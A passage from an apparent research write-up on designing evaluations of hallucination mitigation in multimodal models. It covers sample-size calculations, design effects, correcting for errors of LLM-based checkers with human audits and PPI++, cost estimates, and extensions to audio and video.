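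The evaluation should measure false abstention on questions that have the right image and that the unmodified model answers correctly. In a long answer, a model can also abstain silently by leaving out a fact, which lowers coverage.

Researchers should also decide beforehand what would count as success. They might require a method to keep at least half of its gain on short text and lose no more than two points of coverage. The whole confidence interval for the change in coverage must then lie above −2 points, because a small study could fail to find a significant fall just by having too few answers.

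### How many answers the test needs

Suppose a method lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If every claim were independent, the number needed in each arm (with the method and without it) would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives about 900, and a slightly more exact formula gives 905.

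Claims in the same answer are not independent, because a model that knows little about a person will make several errors about them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the number of claims by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Each arm then needs about 2,600 claims, or 132 answers.

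Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims, which isn't the same quantity as ρ. But 0.1 is still a plausible value for ρ. It would arise if the model had an error rate of about 7% on half of the subjects and 33% on the other half. Researchers should estimate ρ from a small pilot study.

Adding subjects helps more than asking for longer answers. If claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.1, an answer with 20 claims gives about as much information as seven independent claims, and an answer with 100 claims gives only about as much as nine.

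Comparing results with and without the method on each subject means the evaluation needs fewer subjects. Miller calculates that if scores on the same questions correlate at 0.5, analysing the differences can cut the variance by a third. Long answers written with and without the method rarely make the same claims, so researchers would have to compare error rates for each subject instead of individual claims. If 20% of the claims in a biography of Einstein are wrong without the method and 10% are wrong with it, the difference for that subject is 10 percentage points.

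Showing that a gain has shrunk takes more data than showing that it exists. Suppose the gain is 10 points on short text and 5 on long text. Each gain has its own sampling error, so confirming the 5-point difference between them takes roughly twice as many independent claims per arm as confirming a single 5-point gain. The two gains could be the same size even if one is statistically significant and the other is not.

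The design also involves many comparisons, so some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this and calculates sample sizes.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

These numbers assume the checker makes no mistakes. The checker that Obeso and colleagues audited catches 80.6% of false claims and wrongly flags 15.8% of true ones. At those rates, a true error rate of 20% would be measured as 28.8% and one of 15% as 25.5%, so the five-point fall would measure as 3.2 points. Detecting it would take about 2,960 independent claims per arm instead of 905. With 20 claims per answer, that means about 235 answers per arm if the checker's mistakes are independent of one another, and about 430 if the measured errors are as strongly correlated as the true errors.

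Checkers for answers about images have similar problems. Cheng and colleagues found that their checker caught 78.3% of the contradictions that people had marked and wrongly flagged 17.7% of the items without a contradiction.

Running the same checker repeatedly adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one set of tests from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

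A better remedy is to have people check a sample of the same claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate the checker's error rates and then reverse their effect:

true error rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

For the measured rate of 28.8%, this gives (0.288 − 0.158) ÷ (0.806 − 0.158), or 20%.

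The sample must include claims that the checker accepted, because an audit of only flagged items can reveal false alarms but not the errors that the checker missed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), for example, reports an audit of 606 flagged items. Only 284 were true hallucinations, while 235 were mistakes by the checker and the rest reflected differences between sources or versions of the guidelines.

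Human checking adds its own uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the machine checker accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Narrowing the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points then takes about 200 human-checked answers, even with unlimited machine-checked ones.

Each arm needs its own human-checked sample, even though sharing one would cost less, because a mitigation method can change how often the checker is wrong. If the checker's false-alarm rate fell from 15.8% to 10% while the true error rate stayed at 20%, correcting with the old false-alarm rate would give an estimated error rate of 12.8%, a spurious improvement of about seven points.

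*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A language model that graded the answers put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one shared sample widened that gap to 33 points. The grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

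Each arm therefore needs its own sample in each condition. The method that worked best in Fiedler's tests, PPI++, estimates the error rate as

human rate on the sample + λ × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate on the sample).

Suppose people find errors in 22% of the sampled claims, while the checker flags 30% of the sample and 28.8% of all claims. The sample seems to contain slightly more errors than usual, so with λ = 0.5 the method subtracts half of the 1.2-point difference and estimates 21.4%. It chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the checker is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies only on the human result. In the biology case, this correction correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was three times too large.

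A mediocre checker saves only a modest amount of human work. With the audit's error rates, the best λ is about 0.5, and people would still have to check about 625 independent claims per arm, compared with 905 without a checker. This assumes an unlimited supply of machine-checked claims.

### Practical difficulties

Checking two claims from each answer would keep the effect of clustering small. Each arm would then need about 690 human-checked claims from 345 answers. Short answers can be scored against gold answers, so only the two long conditions need human checking, for a total of about 2,760 claims across four arms. Even if each claim cost $4, the earlier estimate for a whole answer, the total would be about $11,000. Comparing gains between conditions would roughly double that cost. Developers could afford this for a final test, but probably not for every version of a method.

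A picture can also contain clues that the text version lacks. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* gives the example of an athlete in a French national team uniform, which suggests that the athlete speaks French. Some questions were therefore easier with the picture. Researchers could remove questions that people can answer from the picture without knowing who it shows. They could also add a condition in which the model gets both the picture and the name, which would separate the effect of extra visual clues from the effect of having to recognise the subject.

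The test should rely mainly on images of landmarks, paintings and animals. Some commercial models decline to identify people from their faces, so a test that relied on images of people like Einstein would also measure that policy.

The design works best for facts that exist outside the picture. For a photograph of a meal, the text version would have to be a written description, and its writer would already have chosen what to mention. If the description listed every object on the table, answering "Is there a fork?" would only require reading the list, and the long text request would amount to rewriting it. Comparisons between images and text would then be hard to interpret, although researchers could still compare short and long answers about the same photographs.

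People will also disagree about what a good answer should contain. Two people could write each list independently, and their overlap would show how much the coverage score depends on the writer. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) warns that a list written by people is never complete, so using it to measure precision penalises true claims that the writers left out. Researchers should use the list only to measure coverage, and check unlisted claims against the image or other sources. Judging coverage is also unreliable, as the automatic coverage scores that Cheng and colleagues used had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human scores.

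### Audio and video

For recorded speech, a transcript could replace the written question or document. It would leave out tone of voice, background noise and often the speaker's identity, so questions that depend on these would need a transcript that also describes them. Reading a transcript doesn't require speech recognition, so giving the model both the recording and its transcript would help to distinguish speech recognition errors from gaps in its knowledge.

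For audio, researchers would replace the no-image control with silence and the wrong-image control with another recording of the same kind, such as a different speaker answering the same question. For video, they would have to remove the sound and the pictures separately, because either alone might be enough to answer. They would also need to test the model on a single frame, to see whether a gain depends on seeing more than one moment, and on shuffled frames, to see whether it depends on their order.

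Claims about video often concern order or duration, such as "She put down the fork before answering the phone". A checker has to find the right seconds of video, so the people who label the errors should record when each event happens. Many systems sample only some frames, and a model can't report an event that falls between them. Both arms should receive the same frames, and researchers should score events missing from those frames separately from events that appear in them.

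Complete coverage lists would be even less realistic for video than for photographs. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* describes exhaustively extracting observations from multimodal sources as impractical. A narrower request, such as an account of what one person does in a two-minute clip, would make the list manageable to write. Checking would still take longer than for a photograph, because people might have to replay the clip for each claim.
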